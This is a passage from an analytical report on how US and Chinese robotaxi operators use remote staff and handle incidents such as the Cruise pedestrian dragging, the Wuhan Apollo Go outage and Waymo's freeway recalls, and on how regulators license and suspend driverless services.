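| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
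| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from car to worker, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms one way | No |
| Aurora (lorries) | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Waymo was the only company with staff abroad. They make up about half of its remote workforce and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one, but Waymo trains them in local American road rules. They leave collisions and conversations with the police to a more senior team in the United States. Every other company required an American licence, though Motional employed a few people who couldn't get one because of a disability.

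The extra 100 milliseconds of delay from the Philippines would be a serious risk if workers there were steering the cars, but they give advice, which takes seconds to arrive anyway. Markey's report treats the delay as a serious risk, though it acknowledges that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The report also raises the concern that foreign law might govern cybersecurity and data protection at an overseas centre, and Markey's February letter warned that hostile actors could seize one. Those concerns apply to both kinds of remote work, but they are about security rather than driving.

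Training and working hours differ more than the table shows. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, and Waymo retests everyone every six months. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. No federal rule covers any of this. Some states set requirements, such as training in California, but according to Markey's February letter, only Florida requires remote staff to be in the United States.

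Waymo and Tesla differ mainly in how much control they give remote workers. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Waymo also had TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audit its remote operation, partly to check that workers were assisting the cars and not driving them. Tesla's workers can do the riskier job of driving remotely, but Tesla reported no such audit, and in its letter it did not answer the questions about delay and about crashes involving remote staff.

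All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo and Tesla called such information a trade secret, while May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead because companies don't count in a standard way. Motional came closest to an answer, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its requests in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Those shares don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell. Motional was the only company to state plainly that remote staff had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

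May Mobility's objection has some merit. In his letter, Markey refers to a 2021 Reuters story in which a former Waymo remote worker described intervening about 30 times a day, whereas Waymo had reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may well count different things, so a shared definition would help, but the lack of one is a weak reason to publish nothing.

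Waymo's other figures set a loose upper limit on how often remote workers help its cars. The cars were driving four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a remote worker was on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a worker can give at most 120 an hour, so the cars can't have received more than about one answer every three miles. The published figures are equally compatible with one answer every 1,000 miles, which would be a very different level of autonomy.

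### Remote drivers in Wuhan

No equivalent set of letters describes the Chinese companies. One of the better outside accounts comes from Bryant Walker Smith, an American legal scholar who took several rides with Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan and with Waymo in San Francisco in early 2025. His *Comparing Robotaxis* reports that when a Baidu car needs help, a remote driver at a centre in Wuhan steers, brakes and accelerates with controls like those of a car.

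Smith thought he could sometimes feel when a remote driver took over. The software drove very cautiously, keeping well below the speed limit on motorways. At other moments the car drove more assertively, and its steering wheel turned more gradually. Once it got stuck between two streams of merging motorway traffic, and he suspected that a remote driver got it out. He couldn't confirm that anyone had taken over on any of his trips. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, also described safety operators in Wuhan issuing remote commands to avoid obstacles or accidents. If that is accurate, their job goes beyond recovering cars that have already stopped safely.

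Chinese rules require remote staff to be able to take control in an emergency. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let a taxi company replace the onboard safety driver with a "remote safety officer" if the city government agrees and the cars stay within designated areas. There must be at least one officer for every three cars. Officers must also know the routes, hold the relevant professional qualifications and get more training whenever the driving software changes. Cities may set stricter rules.

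Read literally, the guidelines are even stricter. They allow remote officers only for "fully autonomous" taxis and require a staff member on board "highly automated" ones. "Highly automated" is the Chinese term for Level 4, which is how Baidu classifies its cars. Baidu runs them with no staff on board, so local practice must be looser than the national text.

An industry standard being drafted in January 2025 would have set out the remote safety officer's daily routine. The drafters, led by a research institute of the Ministry of Transport, consulted Baidu, DiDi, Pony.ai and WeRide, and found that companies' own rules for the job were incomplete. 中国交通运输协会's *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范 编制说明* (2025) outlines their proposal. Before a shift, the officer would take an alcohol test and check the driving console, the network and the state of the cars. During the shift, the officer would monitor the cars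 and their surroundings and, depending on how serious a problem was, take over or pull the car over. Waymo tests a random 45% of its remote staff for drugs and alcohol every three months, but it doesn't ask them to monitor anything, and their job is closer to answering requests for help.

That makes WeRide's staffing figures puzzling. *WeRide*, a profile by the consultancy ChoZan, reports that the company went from one person per ten vehicles in 2024 to one per 40 in 2025. The later figure is close to Waymo's and far beyond the guidelines' ratio of one to three. Perhaps it includes vehicles outside China or vehicles other than taxis, or perhaps cities no longer insist on the guidelines' ratio. One person can advise 40 cars that rarely need help, but can't meaningfully watch 40 at once. Longport reported that Wang Haojun of Pony.ai has called the ratio one of the keys to running Level 4 cars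 at scale, which is a good reason for every company to publish it using a common definition.

China's national policy seems to be moving towards limiting remote staff to assistance. According to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), which relied on a machine translation, a draft safety standard from MIIT would have limited remote staff's role in driving Level 4 vehicles, allowing them to help after a collision or malfunction, or when a passenger asks. MIIT published the final standard in August 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Xiao and Ge's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) described it as the country's first legally binding standard for such systems, and TechNode listed remote assistance among its subjects.

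### Caution or dependence?

A company that keeps one remote driver ready for every three cars might be very careful, or its software might not cope without one. Even Markey (2026), when he asked NHTSA to investigate, accepted that remote staff may be "an important redundancy mechanism". He was writing about remote assistance, but the point also applies to remote driving. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued in China EV Home's *WeRide CEO* that cars which use remote fallback aren't "true L4". He was talking about competitors, so he had an interest in defining L4 that way.

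Smith proposes a useful test based on what the car does if no human responds. If it reaches a safe stop by itself, it can fairly be called Level 4. If it ends up somewhere unreasonably dangerous, it is arguably only Level 3, whatever the company calls it. He suggests that a Waymo car might fail this test too if it waits for advice by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would have moved on.

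But a car could pass Smith's test and still depend heavily on people. For example, it might always pull over safely without its remote link, but need a human to get it going again on every second trip. So there are two kinds of dependence to measure, one for safety and one for finishing the trip. The following records would help to distinguish both from caution.

| What to record | Caution would look like | Dependence would look like |
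|---|---|---|
| Who starts the intervention | The software asks, usually after stopping | The worker steps in while the car is moving |
| Distance driven remotely | A tiny share, at low speed | A large share, or any at motorway speed |
| What happens when nobody answers | The car gets out of the way | The car blocks traffic or hits something |
| Effect of giving each worker more cars | Little change in crashes and stoppages | More of both |

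The ratio of workers to cars doesn't by itself show how much help the cars need. A company with one officer per three cars may only be following the guidelines. WeRide's move to one per 40 would be good evidence of better software if crashes and stoppages per kilometre stayed flat or fell, but without those rates, the company could just as easily be saving on wages.

From the little evidence available, Baidu's Wuhan operation seems to have depended on remote staff in early 2025. A car that needs rescuing from between two lanes of motorway traffic hasn't reached a safe stop, and a worker who issues commands to avoid accidents is helping to drive. But the evidence is only a few rides by one passenger and a line in a news feature, and Baidu has had nearly two years since then to improve its software. Companies also don't divide neatly by country, since Tesla uses remote driving in Texas and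 the head of a Chinese company disparages the practice.

Waymo and Tesla log every remote session. In China, the guidelines require cars to record any remote control commands they receive and to send key operating data to local authorities in real time. In principle, a transport official in Wuhan could therefore find out how much remote staff do, while a US senator could not. The public in both countries would still not know.

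A regulator could settle the safety question without asking for trade secrets by cutting the data link at random moments during a closed-road trial and recording where the cars stop. The Chinese draft already called for tests of failure scenarios. Measuring how often cars need help to finish a trip is harder because it takes months of ordinary service, and outsiders still need the figure that all seven American companies withheld.

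## What happens after a robotaxi injures someone or a fleet stops?

Two pairs of similar incidents may have come close to providing that test by chance. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Three months earlier, a power cut had stalled much of Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. The other pair are crashes in which a robotaxi ran over a pedestrian who ended up underneath it. One car belonged to Cruise in San Francisco in October 2023, and the other to Hello, a Shanghai bike-sharing company, in Zhuzhou in December 2025.

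All four companies had an incident to explain that they would rather not have discussed, so their conduct afterwards is better evidence of their habits than a routine crash report. But the cases in each pair are only roughly comparable. Cruise had years of experience and General Motors' money, while Hello had been in the business for about six months. A fault in the city's power supply set off the stoppage in San Francisco, while the one in Wuhan apparently began with a fault in Baidu's own system.

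### Cruise and the missing seconds

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but still ran over her before stopping. It then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

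The human driver started the accident, but Cruise's software caused the dragging by misclassifying the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the software was supposed to clear the traffic lane and stop at the kerb, which is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

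Cruise's first public statement said that the other driver had hit the pedestrian and that its own car had braked hard, but not that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. Staff worked out what had happened within hours, but the company kept giving journalists the original account and showed some of them a video that ended when the car first stopped.

On 3 October, Cruise met with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), among others. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise's representatives had planned to play the full video and let officials see for themselves. But a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it had seen footage only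 up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, asked for the complete video and received it on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to NHTSA.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California's Public Utilities Commission stopped the passenger service the same day. Cruise then halted its driverless cars in every other city and recalled all 950 of them for an update that would keep a car still after such a crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

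In its January 2024 report, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, so the conclusion about intent deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

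Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors. That was a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage than the fines. Cruise returned some cars to the road with human drivers in 2024, but its driverless taxi service never resumed, and General Motors stopped funding it that December.

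Much of the information about the Cruise case became public only because officials could force its disclosure. Two agencies compared what Cruise had told them, and federal law made a false report a crime. The detailed American record is therefore good evidence about enforcement in the United States. It also shows that Cruise was poor at the part of safety culture that matters most here, telling regulators bad news before they find it.

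### Hello and the crossing in Zhuzhou

Hello moved into autonomous driving in June 2025 with 3 billion yuan ($422 million) from investors including the battery maker CATL. The Wire China reported that the company planned to have up to 50,000 robotaxis by 2027. Hello began trials in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, in August 2025, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). That November, one of its cars had a collision and did not stop immediately.

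On 6 December, another Hello car ran over two people at a pedestrian crossing. Bystanders filmed police and passers-by trying to lift the car off one of the victims. A hospital told local media that it was treating both in intensive care.

Neither Hello nor the city has published anything that would settle whether the November collision was a missed warning. It looks like one, especially since driving on after an impact had turned the San Francisco crash into a scandal two years earlier. But Hello may have investigated the collision thoroughly and fixed the fault, and the December crash may have had a different cause.

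The local service stopped soon after the December crash. FintecDaily quoted a worker on the city's public hotline, who confirmed the suspension and gave no date for a return. According to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, police collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, and the service was still suspended when the entry was written. Neither the test results nor any penalty appears to be public. Hello did not answer questions from The Wire China and had made no public statement about the crash.

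The available explanations come from one person, whom The Wire China did not name. That person said street cleaning had left the road slippery and the car couldn't stop in time. The person also blamed a hasty rollout, saying Hello had acquired cars from Baidu's Apollo Go but lacked the data, experience and supporting infrastructure to run them safely.

Even if the road was slippery, that would only partly explain what happened, because a careful driver slows down when approaching a crossing on a wet road. In a hypothetical case, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 9 metres to brake to a halt on dry asphalt, where the coefficient of friction is about 0.7, and about 16 metres if water cuts the friction to 0.4. Slowing to 30 km/h reduces the braking distance on the wet road to about 9 metres. Investigators would therefore want to know whether Hello's software recognised the wet surface and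 what speed it chose.

The AI Incident Database lists Baidu as a developer in the Zhuzhou case. If Hello was running Baidu's cars, both Chinese incidents involved technology from the same supplier, so they are weaker evidence about the industry as a whole than two unrelated failures would be.

Zhuzhou's authorities probably acted faster than California's, and they relied less on the company's honesty because the video was already online. An analyst at the research firm EqualOcean told The Wire China that the crash had made smaller cities less enthusiastic about robotaxis. Those cities still had to decide which operators to trust without a published account of what had gone wrong.

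### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions, blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

Waymo published its explanation on 23 December. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

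Such a system can work well for years and then fail within minutes. Waymo has about 70 remote workers, and the other figures in this example are invented. If each request takes 30 seconds, the workers can answer 140 a minute. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes, making 400 arrivals a minute. If the cars ask for help at a quarter of these arrivals, the workers receive 100 requests a minute and no lasting queue forms. If the cars ask at half, the workers receive 200, and the queue initially grows by 60 cars a minute.

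Hiring more workers would have raised the limit, but Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It did this by sending its cars information about local power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Waymo had since released the software update.

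Gioino put Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, fewer than the roughly 1,600 that reportedly stalled. The larger number may count stoppages rather than separate cars, since one car can stall at several junctions.

San Francisco held a hearing on 2 March 2026, ten weeks after the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained that police and other responders had to move the cars. She said responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which she did not think was tenable. Her complaint was partly about who has to deal with a failure. Waymo's software fix might make another jam less likely, but it would not by itself supply people to clear the road.

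Waymo's explanation is better evidence of openness than its crash reports, because the Standing General Order requires reports of crashes but not of cars that merely stop. Waymo named a weakness in its own design instead of putting all the blame on the power company. But it had strong reasons to speak, since people all over the city had filmed the cars and the Public Utilities Commission, which can restrict its service, was looking into the incident. No independent investigation has confirmed Waymo's explanation.

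Waymo's quick restart looks less cautious. It was carrying passengers again two days before it announced the fix, so another large power cut in between could have caused the same jam. The company may have judged that unlikely, or put extra staff on duty. Still, its pause lasted about a day, while Baidu's in Wuhan lasted four months. No penalty for the San Francisco stoppage appears to be public.

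### Apollo Go in Wuhan

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of stationary robotaxis at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). The cars had stopped on ring roads and elevated roads as well as ordinary streets. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) called Waymo's San Francisco outage similar but "less dramatic". The San Francisco outage involved more cars, but a passenger at a dark junction can usually walk away, while one on an elevated road has to stay in the car or step out into fast traffic.

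Passengers' experiences varied widely. FintecDaily described one car that stopped after turning a corner and displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and left with the promise of a refund. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that another passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Other accounts describe people stuck for 90 minutes or nearly two hours.

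Police said that the cause was probably a system failure, that passengers had got out unhurt, and that an investigation was under way. They may have been right about injuries, even though some cars had crashed. ETNews's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김현민, 2026) mentioned a report of a rear-end collision, and *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) described several. Neither article named a source for the collisions.

"System failure" explains very little. Suppose 500 cars each independently had a 1% chance of breaking down in a given hour. About five would stop in a typical hour, and 100 would practically never stop in the same hour. When that many cars stop together, they almost certainly share a cause, such as a server, a network or a software update. A useful explanation would include what failed and why the cars couldn't handle the failure.

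| Explanation | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the driving system | A stalled car's screen | An automatic message |
| Network fault | A customer service agent | One passenger's recollection |
| System failure | Wuhan traffic police | A preliminary finding |
| A self-check that stopped the cars as a precaution | An unnamed industry insider | Informed speculation |
| Lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which made the cars stop where they were | 数智研究社 | No source given |

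These explanations are compatible. A server or network failure could have cut the cars off, and each could then have stopped on the spot as its minimal risk condition. If so, Baidu's cars made the opposite mistake to Cruise's car, which tried to clear the lane when it should have stayed still. Engineers have to choose between these responses in advance, and a good choice depends on what the car can still sense. There is no indication that the cars in Wuhan had lost their cameras or steering, so they might have been able to reach an exit or a hard shoulder.

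The insider in the table compared Wuhan with San Francisco, saying that Waymo's cars had also stopped as a mandatory safety precaution. The two stoppages were probably less alike than that suggests. Waymo said its cars were waiting for answers from overloaded staff, and that they crossed thousands of junctions smoothly. More staff would not have helped Baidu's cars if they had stopped because they could not reach their servers.

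### The explanation that never came

On 1 April, Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were investigating the root cause and would publish their findings and the company's corrections. FintecDaily reported that they had not done so by early September, and no official account appears to have followed. Baidu hasn't published a cause either.

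On 18 May, seven weeks after the outage, Baidu's Robin Li told investors that Apollo Go had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale". According to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), he called its safety record industry-leading and did not mention the outage. The finance chief mentioned Wuhan only as the city where the cars had broken even. None of the seven analysts who asked questions brought up the outage.

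Li was slightly more forthcoming on 18 August. In the transcript from Stock Alarm (2026), he attributed a drop in rides to "operational adjustments in certain domestic cities due to regulatory considerations". He also said that Baidu had systematically reviewed its driving systems and procedures, but gave no findings. In its written results that day, Baidu (2026) claimed an "outstanding safety record" and left out the suspension and the number of rides.

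During the same call, Li said Apollo Go's fully driverless cars had averaged about one airbag deployment every 14.4 million km. That implies about 17 deployments over the 240 million km they had driven. The figure is more specific than his later claim that robotaxis are ten times safer than human drivers, though outsiders can't check it. The number of deployments wouldn't change if every car in Wuhan stopped at once, unless something hit a stopped car hard enough to set off its airbags. Companies that measure safety only by crashes can leave out the kind of failure that worried Wuhan and San Francisco.

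Baidu may have stayed silent because the transport bureau had said that the findings would come in an official announcement, and a company under investigation would be unwise to publish its own version first. American companies face a similar limit when they take part in an NTSB investigation, but the NTSB publishes preliminary facts itself, as it did about the school bus in Austin. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) also described an organised online campaign of false information that led Baidu to go to the police. Baidu's lawyers may have feared that any admission would feed the rumours.

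That defence became weaker over the summer. By late July, regulators had reportedly finished their review. On 23 July, Apollo Go's legal department announced that it was suing people who had spread audio linking driverless taxis to missing persons (钛媒体, 2026). So the company was willing to respond publicly to a false story, but it still had not publicly explained the outage. A clear account of the outage might also have helped counter the rumours.

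Passengers got some information indirectly. 王 noted that when Apollo Go cars returned to other cities, they carried new cards showing where to find the emergency door release and the escape hammer. On 18 August, the day of Li's second call, the company updated the risk notice in its app. FintecDaily reported that the notice described the technology as still being tested, listed network faults, lost connections, hacking and power cuts as known risks, and treated a booking as acceptance of them. It is reasonable to warn people about network faults, but passengers can't judge how much risk they are accepting unless someone tells them why the last failure, which may have been a network fault, stranded so many of them.

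Apollo Go resumed service gradually. In late June, its app still listed Wuhan as an open city, but anyone who tried to book found no cars. Service had returned in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei. People began seeing Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's roads again in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, they could book rides in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city, although users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网 reported that local officials later described road tests before a phased return, which suggests that the August service was still well short of the old one.

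No fine has been announced, but the interruption cost Baidu fares. Apollo Go's fully driverless rides fell from 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 to about 1 million in the second. 王 put the fare for a 10 km trip in Wuhan at 4 to 16 yuan. If that is typical of the 2.2 million missing rides, Baidu lost roughly 9 to 35 million yuan ($1.3 million to $5.2 million). That is the same order of magnitude as Cruise's fines and at most about 0.1% of Baidu's quarterly revenue. One passenger who had been stuck on an elevated road told 王 that the only compensation was a half-price voucher.

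### The freeze on new permits

If press reports are right, the Chinese government's response extended well beyond Baidu. In April, MIIT and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own operations and strengthen monitoring. The agencies also stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. That prevented companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities. Existing services could continue, and Pony.ai and WeRide both said theirs were running normally.

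Bloomberg attributed the freeze to unnamed sources, and Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, could not immediately verify it. The ministries did not respond to either agency, but Reuters reported the order for local self-inspections without relying on anonymous sources. The report that the freeze had ended, which The Star carried on 24 July as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), also relies on unnamed sources. They told Bloomberg that the review had finished in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first permits reportedly went to Momenta, an autonomous driving company, for trials in Shenzhen.

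Li's remark about "regulatory considerations" supports the reports that officials had restricted Baidu's own service, but it doesn't confirm a national freeze. In April, Pony.ai said that its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going to plan, which would be possible during a freeze if it didn't need new permits yet. Its fleet also grew from about 1,160 robotaxis at the end of 2025 to 2,768 by the end of September 2026, but most of the new cars may have arrived before April or after June, gone abroad, or been covered by existing permits. The freeze probably happened, since Bloomberg reported both its start and its end in some detail, but outsiders can't tell how strictly cities applied it.

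Pausing the whole industry because one company's cars failed may seem excessive. California suspended Cruise and let Waymo keep driving. But the right breadth depends on the cause. If Baidu's cars stopped because of a badly configured server, freezing Pony.ai's permits achieved little. If they stopped because they relied on a distant computer in a way that other companies' cars also did, a broad pause made sense. Regulators who didn't yet know the cause had good reason to slow everyone down while they found out. On the evidence of these two stoppages, Chinese regulators were the more willing to stop first and ask questions afterwards. (They had also paused permits in 2024, when taxi drivers' protests were the main concern.)

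Keeping the findings private reduces that benefit. Officials may have told other Chinese operators what went wrong, but foreign regulators and passengers need to know too. In July, while its Wuhan cars were only starting to reappear, Apollo Go launched a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai and began road tests in London. If its cars there depend on the same kind of connection, the cause of the Wuhan outage matters to both cities. Baidu or the Chinese government may have briefed the two cities privately. But without a published account, competitors and independent engineers can't check other systems for the same weakness. Aviation gets much of the value of its accident reports from checks like these.

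| Incident | Speed of action | Breadth of action | Public explanation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco | State suspension after 22 days | All its driverless cars in California; the company then stopped elsewhere | Misleading at first; detailed outside review after nearly four months | About $2.1 million in penalties; admission of a false report; driverless service never returned |
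| Hello, Zhuzhou | Service stopped soon after the crash | One company in one city | None from the company; test results not public | Police investigation; no published penalty; no known return |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Company paused the same evening and restarted the next day | One company in one city | Company's own account of cause and fix after three days | City hearing after ten weeks; no known penalty |
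| Apollo Go, Wuhan | Company paused by the next day; partial return after four months | Baidu's service in several cities; reported national freeze on new permits | Preliminary police statement; promised findings not published | Official investigation; no published penalty; company's rides down by two-thirds in a quarter |

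## Who licenses driverless cars, and who can take them off the road?

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and each state decides who may operate it. California suspended Cruise's permits after a crash in 2023, ending its driverless service. Georgia could not have done the same, because it doesn't issue such permits. In China, ministries write the national rules and cities issue most of the permits.

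### What the federal government checks

American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and can then sell it without waiting for NHTSA to inspect it. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* that these standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. For example, a federal test checks whether a car stops within a set distance once the brakes are applied, but none checks whether the software would apply them for a child running into the road.

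NHTSA's main power applies after the cars are on the road. Its staff look for signs of defects in sources such as the crash reports that companies must file, and can open an investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), Waymo told the agency that day and filed the formal report five days later. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an investigation that can end in a recall.

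A robotaxi recall mostly involves paperwork and a software update. The company usually decides itself that a defect exists, then has five working days to notify NHTSA and explain how it will fix it. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses, but it doesn't approve the remedy in advance. When Waymo announced a recall in June 2026, NHTSA (2026) replied with a letter acknowledging the notice and asking the company to check the details. The cars can keep driving during a recall unless the company or a state stops them.

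NHTSA can open a recall query if a remedy seems to have failed, as it did in November 2026 for the school-bus update that Waymo had rolled out a year earlier. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### What the states check

Ahsan and colleagues compared nine states and the District of Columbia and found three main approaches. In Georgia and North Carolina, a company can start once it has registered and insured its cars and declared that they comply with existing law. Arizona and Washington also require a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and crash reports, but they don't issue a permit. California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia require some form of official authorisation before a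 company can start.

Rules vary widely even within the last group. Texas introduced its permit only in September 2025 and has few requirements, one of which is a recording device in the car. It also bars cities from regulating driverless vehicles, so Austin couldn't have banned Waymo's cars for passing school buses. The District of Columbia requires a safety driver. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reported that a bill to allow driverless taxis there died in committee on 12 November 2026.

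California has the most elaborate system. A new company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to the DMV for a deployment permit. The permits that the California DMV (2021) issued to Cruise and Waymo allowed the companies to charge the public for their services, though carrying passengers commercially also requires permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Both agencies stay involved as a service changes. In November 2025, the DMV approved a new map of where Waymo's cars could operate, but Waymo still had to file an update with the commission.

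The state tightened this process in 2026. According to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must now complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) in each testing phase for a car and 500,000 miles for a heavy lorry. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its vehicles and operations are acceptably safe. Police can now cite the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, whereas previously they could ticket only a human driver.

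Some of the new rules address a complaint from San Francisco's emergency managers after the power cut. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary no-go zone, and Sierra Daily News reported that cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. A company whose cars don't comply may have its permit restricted or suspended. Cars still can't leave the zone if they are unable to move, as apparently happened to Baidu's in Wuhan.

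### Waymo and the closed freeways

Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026 tested most of these powers. Its cars first drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. A month later, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo explained in the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

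| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix; restrictions on freeway driving follow | Waymo |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area; new freeway restrictions the next day | Waymo |
| 8–12 June | Decision to recall 3,871 cars and notice to NHTSA | Waymo |
| 16–29 June | Software update reaches the fleet; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June | Waymo |
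| 1 October–9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | – |
| 11 November | Ban on driverless freeway operation in California | California DMV |
| By 17 November | Freeway service halted nationwide | Waymo |
| 19 November | New recall filed, with no finished remedy | Waymo |

The June update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. These changes didn't solve the problem. There were at least 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough, since Waymo had more cars by the autumn, had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and doesn't publish its freeway mileage. The faults may also have differed in detail. Even so, a good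 fix should have made a bigger difference.

On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It drove briefly on the hard shoulder before police blocked its path, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The DMV's ban took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

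The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. That reverses the burden of proof. In June, by its own account, Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return to the freeway, and they began returning four days before the whole fleet had the new software. (The first cars back may all have had the update.)

California's order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, three of the five freeway markets listed in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The halt came days after the DMV's decision, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). One state's order had in effect changed Waymo's national service, but only because Waymo chose to extend the halt.

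Waymo's own conduct was mixed. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents, before it knew the cause. If its account is right and no regulator ordered the restriction, this is good evidence that the company was willing to stop when unsure. In the autumn, Waymo had recorded eight incidents by 6 November and was still driving on Bay Area freeways three days later. It may have judged each incident minor, and it reported no collisions or injuries. But it already knew that its cars had this weakness and that one fix had not been enough, so it had less excuse for waiting than in the spring.

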